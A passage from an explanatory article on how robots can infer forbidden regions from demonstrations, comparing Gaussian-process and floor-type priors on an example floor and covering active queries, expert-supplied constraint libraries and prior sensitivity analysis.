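| Unicycle, second constraint | 0% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third constraint | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 0.81% | 5.77% |
| Point robot in three dimensions | 0.86% | 2.76% |

The method made fewer errors in every case and also did better in tests on a seven-joint robot arm. In the unicycle tests, both methods correctly classified most of each obstacle's interior, and the main improvement was near the boundaries. This is good evidence that chosen demonstrations can show more accurately where an obstacle's boundary lies, but weaker evidence that the method would discover an isolated prohibition in a place like C.

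The prior affects which demonstrations the method requests. With a fixed kernel, a GP's posterior variance depends on where the observations are, but not on their values. Suppose the learner has observed $g$ at two points 4 metres apart. If the length-scale is 1 metre, the midpoint keeps 96% of its prior variance. If it is 3 metres, the midpoint keeps only 9%, so the learner has little reason to request a demonstration there, even if a narrow post stands at that point. Qiu and colleagues fit the kernel's settings to the data by marginal likelihood, the same average used to compare priors. But the data come only from boundaries the demonstrators have touched.

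The learners on the example floor would also ask different questions. If each asked about the cell whose status it was least sure of, the GP learner would choose B and the floor-type learner would choose E. The floor-type learner would never ask about B or D, because it assigns both zero probability of being forbidden. A learner with a mistaken prior may therefore fail to request the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

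Priors are easier to compare using states on which they disagree. The GP learner gives C a 5% chance of being forbidden, while the floor-type learner gives it 99.93%, so one trip that tests whether the driver avoids C can do more to separate these priors than thousands of the original errands. Suppose the designer requests a delivery to a shelf just beyond C, for which an unconstrained driver would cross C 90% of the time. If the driver goes around, the result favours the floor-type prior by about 7 to 1. If the driver crosses C, it favours the GP prior by about 1,400 to 1.

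Asking for an explanation could take even less effort. The answer to "May the robot cross C?" covers only one cell, but the answer to "Why do you avoid A?" can reveal whether the ban applies to red flooring, the area around A or A alone. That explanation changes the assumed link between seen and unseen places, which no number of trips around A could do.

### Where the prior comes from

A designer who can't request enough demonstrations can still use evidence from other buildings. Complete site rules are especially useful because they cover places that delivery drivers would never visit. They can show whether prohibitions are as common in remote corners as on busy routes, and whether neighbouring cells or cells with the same flooring tend to share a status.

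The learner could use the records as a library of plausible unsafe sets. Suppose an expert supplies 40 floor plans and gives each the same prior probability. Ten of them forbid cell A while permitting every cell the drivers crossed, and six of those ten also forbid C. The other 30 conflict with the trips or have become very improbable because they permit A. The learner therefore gives C about a 60% chance of being forbidden.

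This figure depends on only ten relevant plans. If they were a random sample of similar buildings, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share that forbid C would run from about 26% to 88%. The designer should also reserve some prior probability for plans outside the library. Otherwise, the learner will assign zero probability to any combination of prohibitions that the expert left out.

Kim and colleagues also rely on the designer to supply a class of reasonable constraints. In two simpler tests, they told the learner that the constraint was a linear function of the robot's speed or position, and it recovered the true limit from demonstrations of a single task. When they added noise to the demonstrator's actions, the learner no longer recovered the exact limit, though its policy was as safe as the demonstrator's and earned more reward. Good behaviour on the demonstrated task therefore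 does not confirm that the class contains the right description.

In their bound, the required number of tasks grows logarithmically with the number of candidates, so expanding the earlier class from 1,000 candidates to a million raises it by only about 70%. This is a good reason for an expert to include unusual constraints. But the guarantee holds only if the true constraint is in the class, and it covers only the tasks the robot is likely to face.

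An expert who can't provide whole floor plans may be able to answer simpler questions. A site manager might estimate that 5% of cells are forbidden and that about a third of the cells next to a forbidden one are forbidden too. These answers roughly match the GP prior with a length-scale of one cell on the example floor. Asking how often two distant red cells share a status would show whether the prior also needs to link cells of the same floor type.

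A language model could propose constraints from a description of the building, but the designer would also need to check its probabilities. If it gives 100 places each a 10% chance of being forbidden, about ten of them should be forbidden. The test has to use buildings whose rules are known, and it has to include places off the usual routes, because good predictions about forklift aisles wouldn't show that the model can predict which remote storage areas are closed.

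### Reporting what depends on the prior

Whichever source supplies the prior, a sensitivity analysis can show how much the result depends on it. The designer repeats the inference with several plausible priors and reports how the beliefs change. For a single state, let $q$ be the prior probability that it is forbidden and $B$ the Bayes factor from the demonstrations. A small change in $q$ changes the posterior probability by

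$$\frac{B}{(1 + (B-1)q)^2}$$

times as much. If $B = 1$, as it nearly is for C, this multiplier is 1, so the whole change reaches the posterior. For A, with a 5% prior and a Bayes factor of about 27,000, the multiplier is only 0.015.

But changing $q$ alone misses the effect of links between cells, so the next table shows two ranges. The first comes from the independent, GP and floor-type priors, all with a 5% starting probability for each cell. The second comes from the independent prior with starting probabilities from 1% to 20%.

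| Cell | Range across the three 5% priors | Range with an independent prior of 1% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.93% | 99.6% to 99.99% |
| B | 0% to 32% | 1% to 20% |
| C | 5% to 99.93% | 1% to 20% |
| D | 0% to 5% | 1% to 20% |
| E | 5% | 1% to 20% |

If the designer varied only the starting probability, C would look no more sensitive to the prior than D. Varying only the links would make E look completely settled, even though all three learners have kept the same 5% assumption, so agreement between priors can be mistaken for evidence. Listing each cell's Bayes factor beside its range would prevent this, since the factor is about 27,000 for A and close to 1 for E.

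The analysis should also report whether changing the prior changes the robot's choice. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10, the robot avoids A unless its starting belief that A is forbidden is below about 4 in a million. For C, under an independent prior, the choice changes at a starting belief of 10%, which is well within the range that reasonable designers might choose. If an errand will cross C, someone should check that cell first.
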